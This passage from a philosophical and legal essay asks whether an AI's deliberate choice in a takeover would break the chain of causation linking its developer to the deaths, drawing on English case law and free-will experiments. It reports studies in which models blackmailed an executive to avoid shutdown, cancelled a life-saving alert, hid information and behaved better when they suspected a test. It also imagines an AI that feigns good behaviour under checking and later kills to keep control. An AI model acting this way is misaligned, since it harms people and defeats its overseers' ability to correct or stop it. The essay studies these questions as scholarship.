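Thomas Corr's death involved a much more deliberate act than Bosque's. A metal panel hit Corr on the head at work and left him with severe headaches, unsteadiness and trouble sleeping. He became depressed, and six years after the accident, in May 2002, he threw himself from a multi-storey car park. His widow sued his employer, IBC Vehicles. Irwin Mitchell's *Suicide After Accident At Work* reports that the company admitted liability for the accident but not for the suicide.

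In February 2008, four months after *Kennedy*, the House of Lords unanimously held the company responsible for Corr's death. Corr had jumped deliberately to kill himself, but would not have done so without the company's negligence. A case note, *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, quotes the judges' question, which was whether his act broke the chain of causation. Thompsons' *Employer liable for worker's suicide* quotes Lord Bingham's answer that it did not, because it was not the voluntary, informed decision of an adult of sound mind. A second summary by Thompsons says Corr was not insane, but was not fully responsible for his actions either. Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13* likewise reported that Corr's actions were "not sufficiently voluntary".

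So planning and intending an outcome is not enough. Bosque's act broke the chain even though, unlike Corr, he did not mean to die. The two cases come from different areas of law, and Lord Bingham warned in *Kennedy* that causation is not a single concept to be applied mechanically in every context. (He had in mind a river-pollution case in which a stranger's act had not relieved a company of liability.) But he described what else is needed in similar terms in both cases.

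In *R v Pagett* (1983), the later agents were healthy, well-trained police officers. Pagett fired at them while using a sixteen-year-old girl as a human shield, and they instinctively fired back and killed her. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. On appeal, Lord Justice Goff took two examples of non-voluntary conduct from Hart and Honoré's book: a reasonable act of self-preservation and an act done in performance of a legal duty. He held that neither breaks the chain of causation when the accused's own wrongful act prompted it. The Middle Temple papers reprint this passage as the Court of Appeal quoted it in *R v Wallace* (2018).

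According to *Smith and Hogan's Criminal Law*, a textbook quoted in the same *Wallace* judgment, a third party's free, deliberate and informed act relieves the earlier agent of responsibility, with some exceptions, whether or not it was foreseeable. Any other act does so only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. In *Maybin*, a case about a bar fight, Canada's Supreme Court held that an act is foreseeable enough if its general nature and the risk of harm could be foreseen.

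Developers have discussed AI takeovers publicly for years, so they could hardly say that the general danger was unforeseeable. If the AI's choice was free, deliberate and informed, the developer can at least begin to argue that the deaths were the AI's doing. Otherwise the choice is like the tide that drowned the unconscious woman on the beach, and the developer probably remains a cause.

### Moore's seven conditions

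Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fuller account of who can break the chain. He derives it from Anglo-American cases, and it includes seven conditions. The later agent must:

- act after the earlier agent, and so not be a co-causer of the harm;
- do something causally significant;
- act independently of any motive that the earlier agent supplied;
- be highly culpable, usually through intending the harm and sometimes through recklessness, but not through mere negligence;
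- act voluntarily in the narrow sense, and so not by reflex or while asleep, unconscious, in shock or under hypnosis;
- be free from coercion by threats, natural necessity or a sense of legal duty;
- be a responsible agent, and so not very young, insane or very drunk.

Moore does not list knowledge separately, although *Kennedy* plainly requires it. His other conditions are difficult too, but independence raises a special problem for AI, because developers help form whatever motives a system has by training it. Whether a trained motive can be the AI's own needs separate treatment.

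A takeover would come after the system's training and release, but a developer might still be running the system on its own computers while the killing was under way. A critic could say that the developer was then contributing at the same time as the AI rather than before it. The tourniquet case suggests that this might not matter much, because Rogers was holding the belt during the injection and the Lords still treated the injection as the other man's own act. If a developer's employees wanted a takeover and worked with the AI to bring it about, they would be more like Byram on his own account, and the AI's choice would not relieve them of responsibility.

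The AI's contribution would clearly be significant if it ran the factories or the weapons itself. It might instead trick a laboratory's staff into making a pathogen. Lawyers call people deceived in this way innocent agents, and the law treats the harmful act as that of whoever used them because the deception means it isn't properly their own. If the staff knew what they were making and chose to make it, their choice might displace the AI's as the cause of the deaths, just as the AI's choice might displace the developer's.

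### What an AI's behaviour can show

Experiments can help test for intention, control and knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models from the AI company Anthropic. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it often represented a possible rhyme internally before it began the line. If the researchers suppressed or replaced that word, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to a different ending. The plan covered only a few words, but it influenced how the model reached its goal, as a plan should.

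In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. Nobody had told the models to do any of this. In their written reasoning, they often worked out why blackmail would serve their purpose, and some acknowledged that it was unethical.

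Models also conceal things. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of test runs. After training designed to prevent this, the rate fell to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, because models behaved better when they thought they were.

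What a model knows about its situation matters here. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model at telling them apart, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

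Recognising a test is evidence of intelligence, but it makes it harder to claim that a harmful act was informed. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The higher rate is more worrying for safety, and it is also better evidence of an informed choice. If the model had mostly blackmailed people it believed were fictional, it would have been in a position like that of Michael Massee, who did not know that his prop gun was dangerous.

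Some philosophers doubt that such behaviour belongs to the model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, perhaps one based on the many threatened robots in fiction. They also warn that this is little comfort if the system can act in the world. An actor who knowingly stabs a colleague to death with a real knife has killed him, whatever the script says. But this comparison assumes an actor behind the role who knows the knife is real. If a language model is only a succession of roles, it may be unclear whose deliberate act the killing would be.

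All this evidence comes from staged situations, although AI agents had also caused real incidents by 2026. It shows what models can do more than what they usually do. That limitation matters less for the question about causation than it would for a forecast. A system that took control against determined human resistance would almost have to plan over long periods, hide its plans and understand its situation, or people would stop it. If humans gradually handed everything over, a takeover might require much less of the AI, and it would then be harder to find a single choice that could break the chain of causation.

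An AI's behaviour would also show whether it had voluntary control in the narrow sense. A power-station controller that opens the wrong valve because of a fault is closer to a man having a seizure than to B pouring his petrol. A system that finds one route blocked and tries another is controlling what it does. If an outsider hijacked the system with hidden instructions, it might seem like a person under hypnosis, but that comparison would help the developer only if the outsider's act could break the causal chain in place of the system's.

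Coercion is more interesting because the models in the blackmail experiment were under threat. Suppose humans are about to switch an AI off, and it kills them to prevent this. Its developer's critics probably could not use *Pagett* to argue that the AI was only defending itself and so did not act voluntarily. Goff's rule covers *reasonable* acts of self-preservation in response to somebody's wrongful act. Killing everyone to stay switched on would be wildly disproportionate, and switching off a dangerous machine is not obviously wrong. The rule would be easier to apply if a shutdown could wrong the AI and the AI used only as much force as it needed to prevent one, but such an AI would have little reason to exterminate humanity.

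### Does a responsible agent have to feel anything?

Observers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI is a responsible or culpable agent, because people disagree about what responsibility and culpability are. An observer might be sure that an AI meant to kill and still doubt that it could deserve blame for anything.

Bosque's act broke the causal chain even though he was not culpable, so perhaps a developer could argue that an AI's act would too, even if the AI was not culpable. But Bosque harmed only himself, and the Lords reasoned that an adult's choices about his own life are his own. The victims of a takeover would have made no such choice. Moore's condition seems designed for harm to other people, where it is less clear why an innocent later act should relieve a guilty earlier agent of responsibility.

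In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that AI systems could in principle be responsible. He compares them to corporations, which are also non-human agents with goals. On the account he developed with Philip Pettit, an agent is fit to be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options with access to the relevant evidence, and has enough control to choose between them. None of these conditions is defined in terms of feelings. List does not think every goal-directed system qualifies. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of moral judgment, or if some arrangement transfers liability to somebody else.

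On this view, a takeover by a system that could not tell right from wrong would leave its developer causally responsible, however clever the system was. A system that judged the killing to be wrong and went ahead anyway would be a better candidate for breaking the developer's causal responsibility. The models that called blackmail unethical before committing it are a little like that second system. But they might have been repeating what people usually say about blackmail, so their statements are weak evidence that ethics can guide what they do. It would be better evidence if a system reliably changed its behaviour in new situations when it encountered new moral reasons.

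Carissa Véliz's *Moral Zombies* (2021) argues that even this would not be enough. She imagines beings that behave exactly like moral agents but have no experiences, and says that algorithms are such zombies. On her view, nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain feels like. To a system that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by number. She concludes that such a system cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons and is neither autonomous nor accountable.

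One reply is that an AI would not need to know what pain is like to know what is wrong with killing everybody, because killing can be painless. An AI could know that people have plans, that they want to live and that death would end everything they care about. Véliz could answer that the AI would know these facts without grasping why they matter, because nothing matters to it. The disagreement is then about whether a responsible agent has to care about reasons or only has to recognise and respond to them.

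Courts generally treat people with severe psychopathy as responsible if they understand what they are doing and can control it, even though they may feel very little for their victims. This suggests that the law does not require much moral feeling. It is weaker evidence that the law could do without feeling altogether, because a psychopath can suffer and has a life that can go well or badly. Corporations are a better counterexample to the idea that responsibility requires feeling, since nobody thinks a company can feel pain. But a company's decisions are made by directors and employees who do have experiences, so its moral understanding may come from them. An AI that had cut humans out of its decisions could not get moral understanding this way.

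In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose a compromise in which an artificial agent can be accountable for a morally bad action, in the sense of being its source, without being responsible in the sense that makes blame appropriate. This fits the ordinary distinction between causing harm and being to blame for it, but it doesn't show that the AI's action would break the causal chain. A falling branch can also be the source of a death, and Hart and Honoré required more of B than being the source of the harm.

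Lord Bingham's exceptions don't decide the matter either. A ten-year-old can feel pain as well as any adult, so sentience is not enough for full responsibility. The child lacks judgment, the drunk lacks control and the deceived person lacks knowledge. List can fairly point out that these are all limits on what a person can do. But Véliz can also fairly point out that the judges had no reason to mention sentience, because every defendant and victim they had ever seen was sentient.

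Whether an AI's act could break the causal chain may depend on what the doctrine is for. If a deliberate act breaks the chain because it is a satisfying place to stop explaining, an unfeeling AI's act probably could too, since its plan would explain the deaths as well as a human murderer's would. But Hart and Honoré also appealed to respect for persons, who need to see their actions as their own. It is hard to see why a system with no inner life would need this, or how attributing its deeds partly to its makers would disrespect it. The summary of *Corr* on i-law, a legal database, gives another rationale, fairness to the earlier agent. The question would then be whether it is unfair to hold the developer to account for a danger it knowingly created.

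Another argument for the stricter view comes from the law on accomplices. Glanville Williams, in a passage that the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*, observed that the law invented accomplices because people who encourage a crime do not count as causing it. An accomplice's guilt derives from the guilt of the person who commits the crime, so Kennedy could not be Bosque's accomplice, because Bosque committed no crime. Likewise, if an AI could break the chain without being capable of guilt, its developer might be neither the killer nor the killer's accomplice, and nobody would answer for the extinction. This is a reason to let a choice break the chain only if the chooser can take over the responsibility. A defender of List's side might reply that the tree that fell on the bruised man also broke the chain, although nobody could blame the tree. But the tree's fall was a coincidence, and a takeover that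 developers had foreseen would not be one.

### How free are the humans?

So far the standard has been that of a free human adult, with the AI as the doubtful case. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, which revisits Williams's article "Finis for Novus Actus?", argues that the standard is itself an idealisation. It describes Bosque as an addict craving his next fix. Philosophers commonly use somebody in that condition as their example of an *unfree* agent, one whose desires control him, yet the Lords made him a model of free, deliberate and informed choice. (The agreed facts mention only that he wanted something to help him sleep.)

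The later courts may share some of this unease. When the Court of Appeal explained in *Field* that Farquhar drank his whisky voluntarily, it mentioned that he was not an alcoholic, and so had no addiction that might have made him less able than others to decide freely. If addiction can affect whether drinking is voluntary, it is not obvious why it could not also affect whether injecting heroin is.

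The article finds the opposite problem in *Pagett*. The police officers' shot was voluntary, and careless enough to make them liable in a civil court for negligently killing the girl. But the criminal court had to describe it as less than a free act in order to hold Pagett responsible. The article makes a similar complaint about how the law treats victims' choices. In *Roberts*, the test was whether a victim's reaction to unwanted advances was so "daft" that nobody could have foreseen it. In *Blaue*, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons, after careful thought, and the court still held that her attacker caused her death. A doctrine that prized free and deliberate choice would surely treat her considered refusal as more of a break in the chain of causation than a panicked reaction like the one in *Roberts*.

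*Wallace* is the hardest case to reconcile with the formula. Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former lover, leaving him paralysed, disfigured and in constant pain. He moved to Belgium and asked for euthanasia. Doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and well considered, and they ended his life. His decision was about as deliberate and well informed as a decision can be. The trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer for murder, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that a jury could find that Wallace's attack caused his death, even though he and his doctors had chosen to end his life. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder, and she received a life sentence with a minimum term of twelve years.

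The article concludes that courts weigh several things, including how foreseeable the later act was, and that "free, deliberate and informed" describes this poorly. Defenders of the formula, such as Simester, instead criticise the decision in *Wallace* for departing from it. The Supreme Court's support for *Kennedy* strengthens their legal position, at least where a supplier has only provided an opportunity, but it does not resolve the philosophical complaint about addicts.

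If a man who badly wants heroin is free enough to break the chain of causation, it seems arbitrary to demand perfect autonomy from an AI. Anyone who says that an AI isn't free because it only does what its training disposes it to do should explain why an addict's cravings don't make him unfree too. Still, Kennedy's lawyers did not have to prove that Bosque was free, because the law presumed it of him as an adult of apparently sound mind. It presumes this of nearly everybody, partly out of respect and partly because trials would be unworkable otherwise. No court has extended that presumption to an AI system, so a developer that wanted to rely on its system's freedom would have to establish it.

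## The agent made to order: whether a choice is independent when others formed the chooser

One of Moore's conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the later agent must act independently of any motive the earlier agent supplied. The stranger who relights the prison bomb because he enjoys explosions clearly meets this condition, since the bomber did not give him that taste. It is harder to tell whether an AI meets it. A developer trains a system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, and whatever the system ends up wanting (if it wants anything) results from this process. If that counts as supplying a motive, no trained AI could break the chain of causation, however free its choices were in other respects.

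But people also get motives from other people. A father may raise his son to be cruel, but if the son commits a murder at forty, hardly anyone would say the father caused the victim's death. So either training differs from upbringing in some way that matters, or an AI can act independently on a motive that came from its developer.

### Ernie and the goddess

Philosophers of free will have discussed an agent who is even more thoroughly made to order than an AI. Alfred Mele described him in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), in a passage that John Martin Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011). A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, which means its state at any moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Diana knows both, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow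 into a person who brings about the event. She assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, is mentally healthy, well informed and unusually self-controlled. He thinks about what to do, judges that a certain act would be best, and does it, which brings about the event as Diana planned.

Suppose the act is a murder. Nobody has threatened Ernie, lied to him or drugged him, and he seems at least as free as Bosque was when he injected the heroin. Yet it is tempting to say that the murder was really Diana's doing. Mele builds an argument on this thought:

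1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Mele does not accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step. Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, have to reject one of the two steps.

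Fischer rejects the first. He begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Their son, Ernie, does something significant at the age of thirty, and the failed contraception obviously has no bearing on whether he is responsible for it. Fischer thinks it would make no difference if the couple had wanted a baby, or a particular kind of baby, or even if they had conceived him at that exact moment to make him do this exact thing. He concludes that Diana's intentions are irrelevant too. He also imagines a clinic where a robot implants the zygote after a random-number generator has picked Mary, and he sees no reason why Ernie would be less responsible if Diana did the robot's job with a plan in mind. On Fischer's own theory, responsibility depends on whether Ernie acts from a mechanism that is his own and that responds suitably to reasons.

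Fischer admits that someone who starts with Diana and works back towards John and Mary can reach the opposite conclusion, so he calls the result a stalemate. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2012) distinguishes four readings of Mele's argument and concludes that it does not threaten compatibilism. Other compatibilists accept Mele's first step, that Ernie is not responsible, but reject the second because they say Diana's plan is what makes him different from everybody else.

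If an AI cannot act independently because earlier causes fixed its motives, then in a deterministic universe nobody acts independently, including the man who pours petrol on the forest fire, and Hart and Honoré's doctrine never applies. Anyone who says that an AI cannot act independently because somebody formed it therefore needs to find a relevant difference between being trained and being brought up. A designer's plan is an obvious candidate, but in an AI takeover the developer never planned the killing, so this difference would be missing.

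Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks design matters in itself. He argues that an intelligent machine may choose its actions, but its designers have already settled the beliefs and desires behind those choices. He compares this to covert manipulation, which excuses the person manipulated. Companies are also designed artificial agents, but he thinks they can be responsible because they draw on the free choices of their human members. He concedes that a machine might also be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom.

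This argument applies better to a machine whose goals somebody wrote down than to a large language model. The developers of the models in the blackmail experiments had rewarded some kinds of behaviour and then had to run tests to find out what the models would do. Such training greatly influences a system's goals, but the developer may specify very little about them, and Courtenage's analogy requires the developer to specify the goals as well as influence them.

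Philosophers also distinguish between designing an agent from the start and interfering with one later, for example by giving a gentle person a murderer's values overnight. Derk Pereboom writes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer treats the two cases differently and accepts that an agent can be responsible when the intentional causation is part of its initial design. The distinction could matter for AI because companies often train existing models further. If a thief stole a harmless model and retrained it to kill, the model would be more like the gentle person than like Ernie. A model that had a murderous goal from its first training would have no earlier character to override.

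### Lies, threats and bribes

Courts often deal with people who get others to commit their crimes. At one extreme, those others are innocent agents. Some are deceived, like the laboratory staff tricked into making a pathogen, but Gardner's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also include people hypnotised or drugged to make them more aggressive. A criminal court treats whoever used them as if he had set a spring-gun, even if the result depends partly on chance, as with a revolver that has one bullet in six chambers. A developer therefore could not avoid responsibility merely because its system was unpredictable; the system would have to be an agent whose choice could count.

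The man who pays for a killing is near the other extreme. The criminal law calls the killer the principal and the man who paid him an accomplice, and Gardner points out that this is so even if the accomplice is the boss and the killer his minion. Hart and Honoré draw their line between the two extremes. In *Finis for Novus Actus?* (1989), which defends the autonomy doctrine, Glanville Williams quotes them as saying that an instigator causes somebody to commit a crime only if he uses "threats, lies or authority", while someone who acts after a bribe or disinterested advice acts merely "in consequence of" what the instigator did. Williams prefers to say that the instigator may be a cause in fact either way, but that the law imputes the crime to his words only in the first group of cases. This is a rule of criminal law. Williams notes that in tort, which deals with compensation, both the instigator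 and the person he instigates count as causing the harm.

A bribe supplies a motive as surely as a threat does, so the line cannot simply depend on whether someone received a new motive. Threats and lies interfere with a person's judgment, whereas a bribe leaves the person able to weigh the money against everything else. This seems to conflict with Moore's condition. A hired killer acts on a motive that his employer supplied, so on a literal reading of Moore's list he does not act independently, and his act cannot relieve the employer of causal responsibility. On Hart and Honoré's view, his act can relieve the employer. The disagreement has little practical effect when the killer is human, since a court can convict the employer as an accomplice anyway. It would matter more with an AI incapable of guilt, because its developer could not be an accomplice.

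Training doesn't fit neatly on either side of the line. Engineers "reward" a system with a score that they use to reshape it, and the system's wants come afterwards. A briber, by contrast, offers money to somebody who already wants it. Training therefore seems a deeper kind of influence than bribery, as if the briber had also created the killer's greed, though it need not damage the system's judgment as a lie would. Authority is easier to classify. If a developer trained a system to obey and then ordered it to kill, Hart and Honoré could say that the developer caused the killing.

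In *Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead sent poison to the baby's nurse and called it medicine. A small boy gave it to the baby, and the court treated him as the mother's innocent agent. Williams considers what would happen if the boy had been fourteen and had meant to kill. Under the usual doctrine, his act would prevent a court from convicting the mother as the murderer. Williams accepts that this may seem absurd, but says the mother would still be guilty of attempted murder and could be punished as severely. A closer comparison with an AI would be a fourteen-year-old who meant to kill the baby because the mother had brought him up to hate it.

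### Experiments on manipulated people

Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, tested whether people judge a manipulated agent differently when the manipulator meant the agent to do wrong. In their first study, 78 American participants read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores, after which hungry industrial workers raided a village across the border, stole its food and killed innocent people. In one version the government caused the shortage deliberately to make the workers attack, and in the other it did so by accident. The workers knew nothing about the government's intentions and faced the same shortage in both versions. Participants blamed them less when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35, against 5.32 when it had not).

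The second study, with 334 participants, used the same plot but varied which village the workers attacked. The government always wanted them to attack the Shaki village, but in one version they attacked the Nobi village on the other side of the country instead. Participants gave the workers a blame rating of 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other one, while blame for the government hardly changed. So the effect, though small, seems to depend on whether the agent did what the manipulator wanted. The two versions also differed in whether the government had known what would happen, so foresight may explain part of the difference.

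Phillips and Shaw then asked another 123 people whether the government had caused or made the workers attack. Agreement averaged 5.02 when the government had planned the raid and 3.98 when it had not, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. Later studies, which added three other stories, ruled out the explanation that blaming the manipulator more simply leaves less blame for the agent. Participants also did not think that the workers' situation put more pressure on them in the planned version. They seem to have seen the workers in that version as under the government's control, even though the government had no more power over them than in the accidental version.

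Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated the manipulator's intentions more carefully. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using six stories in which one agent or object affects another and somebody dies. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a nut into a businessman's coffee. The businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded, so he jumps up and knocks the table onto another man, who hits his head and dies. Participants rated each agent from 1 to 7 on causation, blame, moral responsibility and free will, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into one score.

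The businessman's score did not differ significantly according to whether a human or an animal had dropped the nut, whether the tourist had dropped it on purpose, or whether the tourist had foreseen that the businessman would jump. It did depend on what the tourist intended to happen next. The table gives the scores for versions in which the second agent, like the businessman, meant to kill.

| What the first agent's plan added | Second agent's score, without and with it | First agent's score, without and with it |
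|---|---|---|
| Intending the second agent's act, not just foreseeing it | 5.83, 5.47 | 3.86, 4.95 |
| Intending the death, not just foreseeing it | 5.44, 4.87 | 5.13, 6.11 |
| Using mind control, not just changing the surroundings | 5.42, 3.63 | 5.90, 6.50 |

The manipulator's intent to bring about the specific outcome lowered the second agent's score by about half a point and raised the manipulator's by about one point. Mind control lowered the second agent's score much more. In those versions, the tourist spiked the coffee with a drug that made the businessman desperate to kill, bypassing his normal ways of forming desires and deciding what to do. The average score for a murderous second agent fell below the midpoint of the scale only in such cases.

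The separate ratings for causation are harder for Hart and Honoré to explain. When the tourist and the businessman both meant Cedric to die and nobody used a drug, participants gave the tourist 6.08 for causing the death and the businessman 5.23. They did not treat the later deliberate act as displacing the earlier one as a cause. The tourist still scored 5.30 when he foresaw the death but only wanted to fluster the businessman.

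Murray and Lombrozo explain the pattern by how robustly an outcome depends on someone's mind. If a wall keeps Romeo from Juliet, he will look for another route, so whether he reaches her doesn't depend much on the details of his situation. The more steps in a causal chain a person intends, the more robustly the outcome depends on that person and the less robustly it depends on the others involved. This also explains why a second agent's intention to kill can reduce the first agent's responsibility, even though it cannot change what the first agent has already done.

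These results give little support to the first step of Mele's argument, because Diana never bypasses Ernie's reasoning. Cova tested zygote cases directly in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* and reports that people's intuitions about them do not support the argument. An AI that had its goals from the start would be like Ernie, because it had no normal desires before training for its developer to bypass.

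The agents manipulated into wrongdoing in these two sets of experiments were human adults or, in some versions, animals and objects, so people might judge a trained AI differently. The intuitions may also be mistaken. Fischer would say that the workers are just as responsible whatever the government hoped for, and it is hard to see how a secret plan could make them less able to refuse. The plan more plausibly affects the government's own responsibility, because it means the government set out to bring about the raid.

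### Three ways an AI could get a murderous goal

Suppose a developer wants everybody dead and trains a system until it wants this too. The system understands what it is doing and kills everyone. This is not strictly an AI takeover, because a human gave the system its goal, but it is a useful comparison. The developer supplied the motive and intended both the act and the outcome, so the AI clearly fails Moore's condition. Fischer could consistently say that the AI was also responsible, if it could respond to reasons, because Ernie's responsibility doesn't rule out Diana's. The answer is less certain under Hart and Honoré's line, since the developer need not have used threats, lies or authority. But it would be odd if someone who created a killer's whole character were less of a cause than someone who had told the killer a single lie.

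Now suppose the developer wants a helpful system and rewards it when people approve of its work. The system instead comes to want control over anything it might need to finish its tasks. It behaves well while people are checking it, and later kills everyone who could take that control away. There is a serious argument that the AI acts independently. Unlike a briber, the developer did not supply a motive to kill, and would have removed the motive if it had noticed it. The deaths match the AI's plan and nobody else's, and they are contrary to everything the developer wanted. They also depend robustly on what the AI wants, because it would look for another route if people blocked the first. On this argument, the developer is more like John and Mary than like Diana.

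I think the argument would be sound if "independent" meant only "not part of the developer's plan". But it is easy to move from there to the claim that an unintended motive makes the AI freer, which does not follow. If a factory carelessly lets a drug leak into a town's water, and a man who drinks it becomes uncontrollably violent and kills his neighbour, he is no freer than if the factory had drugged him on purpose. Likewise, an accidental origin does not make an AI freer if its goal leaves it unable to respond to reasons. If it can respond to reasons, then by Fischer's argument it could do so equally well had its developer given it the goal deliberately.

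The argument also, awkwardly, gives a developer a better excuse the less it understands about what it is making. Courtenage's concession about abstract design has a similar implication. A careless developer can reasonably be treated as less guilty than a murderous one, but it would be stranger to say that it did not cause the deaths at all because it knew so little about its system's goals. Phillips and Shaw's participants did not excuse carelessness to that extent. When the government had destroyed the food by accident and felt terrible about the result, they still gave it a blame rating of 5.05, only slightly below the workers' 5.32.

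A third system might have acceptable goals when its developer releases it and then revise them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. The case for calling the AI's choice independent is probably strongest here, since the AI would be acting against the motives its developer supplied, like an adult who rejects their parents' values. By then it might also have learned from millions of conversations that the developer had no part in. Simester's image of the ping-pong ball in a turbulent stream fits this system better than one that kills people on the day it is released.

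However, the system would have used its original values and habits of reasoning to decide on the revision, and those came from training. One way to judge how much they contributed is to ask whether a differently trained system would have made the same revision after the same experiences. If most systems would have, the training explains little, but if only this one would have, the developer seems to have supplied the motive indirectly. If a user persuaded the system to change its goals, or an outsider retrained it, that person supplied the motive, so the system would not be independent of everyone even if it were independent of its developer.

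### Is it wrong to form a will carelessly?

A critic can accept that an unintended goal is in some sense the AI's own but still argue that the developer wronged people by carelessly creating it. This seems right but incomplete. John and Mary had hardly any influence over what sort of person Ernie would become. A developer chooses what to reward, can test the result and start again, and can decide not to release anything. A developer can also train many versions of an AI and release only the safest, which no parent can do with a child. Anyone with that much influence over what another agent will want presumably has a duty to use it carefully, especially if the agent may become powerful.

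But a wrong is not necessarily a cause, as the blocked footpath shows. To connect the wrong with the deaths, the critic has to explain why forming a will carelessly is wrong. The obvious answer is that the agent may act on it. If so, the AI's decision to kill is what made the carelessness dangerous, and it would be odd if the same decision also relieved the developer of responsibility for the result. Defenders of the developer can object that this argument would also apply to parents. Raising a child carelessly is wrong partly because the child may grow up to hurt people, yet negligent parents are not usually considered a cause of murders their adult children commit.

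The critic has a fairly good answer. Parents owe their duties mainly to the child, and every society accepts that some children will turn out badly, because the only way to avoid that is to have no children. Nobody has accepted a comparable risk from AI on humanity's behalf, and humanity could survive without building the system. The developer is then more like someone with a specific duty to guard other people against a known danger, and courts often hold such a person responsible even when the danger is another agent's free choice.

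## The unlocked house, the stolen yacht and the diesel tank: when the intervention was the foreseen risk

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in Troman's house went out for two hours to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery and clothes. The English Court of Appeal made the decorator pay for what the thief had taken.

As far as anyone knew, the thief acted freely and knew what he was doing. On Hart and Honoré's general principle, his decision to steal ought to have relieved Stansbie of causal responsibility, just as B's petrol relieved A in the forest fire. According to LawTeacher's *Stansbie v Troman*, Stansbie argued that he had no duty to secure a house that its owner still occupied, and that the thief had in any case broken the chain of causation. Lord Justice Tucker disagreed. A summary of *Stansbie* quotes him as saying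 that the negligence was a failure to guard "against the very thing that in fact happened". In a longer passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, he explained that the decorator had to leave the house reasonably secure because thieves might otherwise get in, and he called the thief's entry a direct result of the decorator's negligence.

The House of Lords decided *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* in 1970. In September 1962, three officers had taken some trainees from a Borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. Seven trainees escaped at night, boarded a yacht and set it moving. It hit another yacht, which they then boarded and damaged further. The owners of the second yacht sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

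The case reached the Lords before any trial, so the judges had to assume that the owners could prove everything they alleged. According to the owners, the officers had gone to bed, against their instructions. All the trainees who escaped had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before. The owners said the officers knew or ought to have known that the trainees would probably try to get away by boat and damage something. The Home Office replied that nobody can be liable for a wrong done by another person of full age and capacity who is not his servant or acting on his behalf. Lord Reid thought this did not answer the owners' claim, which was about the officers' own carelessness. He said that if the facts were as alleged, he would hold that the officers' negligence had caused the damage. A majority of the Lords agreed that the Home Office could be liable.

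In the third case, a Welsh company kept a tank of diesel in a yard that drained directly into a river. A low wall around the tank should have contained any spill, but the company had run a pipe over it to a drum outside, apparently because drawing oil from there was more convenient. The tap had no lock. In March 1995 somebody opened it, and the whole tank emptied into the drum and overflowed across the yard and down the drain. Nobody found out who did it. The company had local enemies, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due to start the next day.

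The company was charged with causing polluting matter to enter the river, an offence that does not require proof of carelessness. It argued that whoever opened the tap had caused the pollution. The trial court thought the company's precautions so poor that they were a "significant cause" of the escape, even if the stranger's act was the major cause. The company lost its final appeal in the House of Lords in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), also reported as *Environment Agency v Empress Car*.

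### A duty that would otherwise be empty

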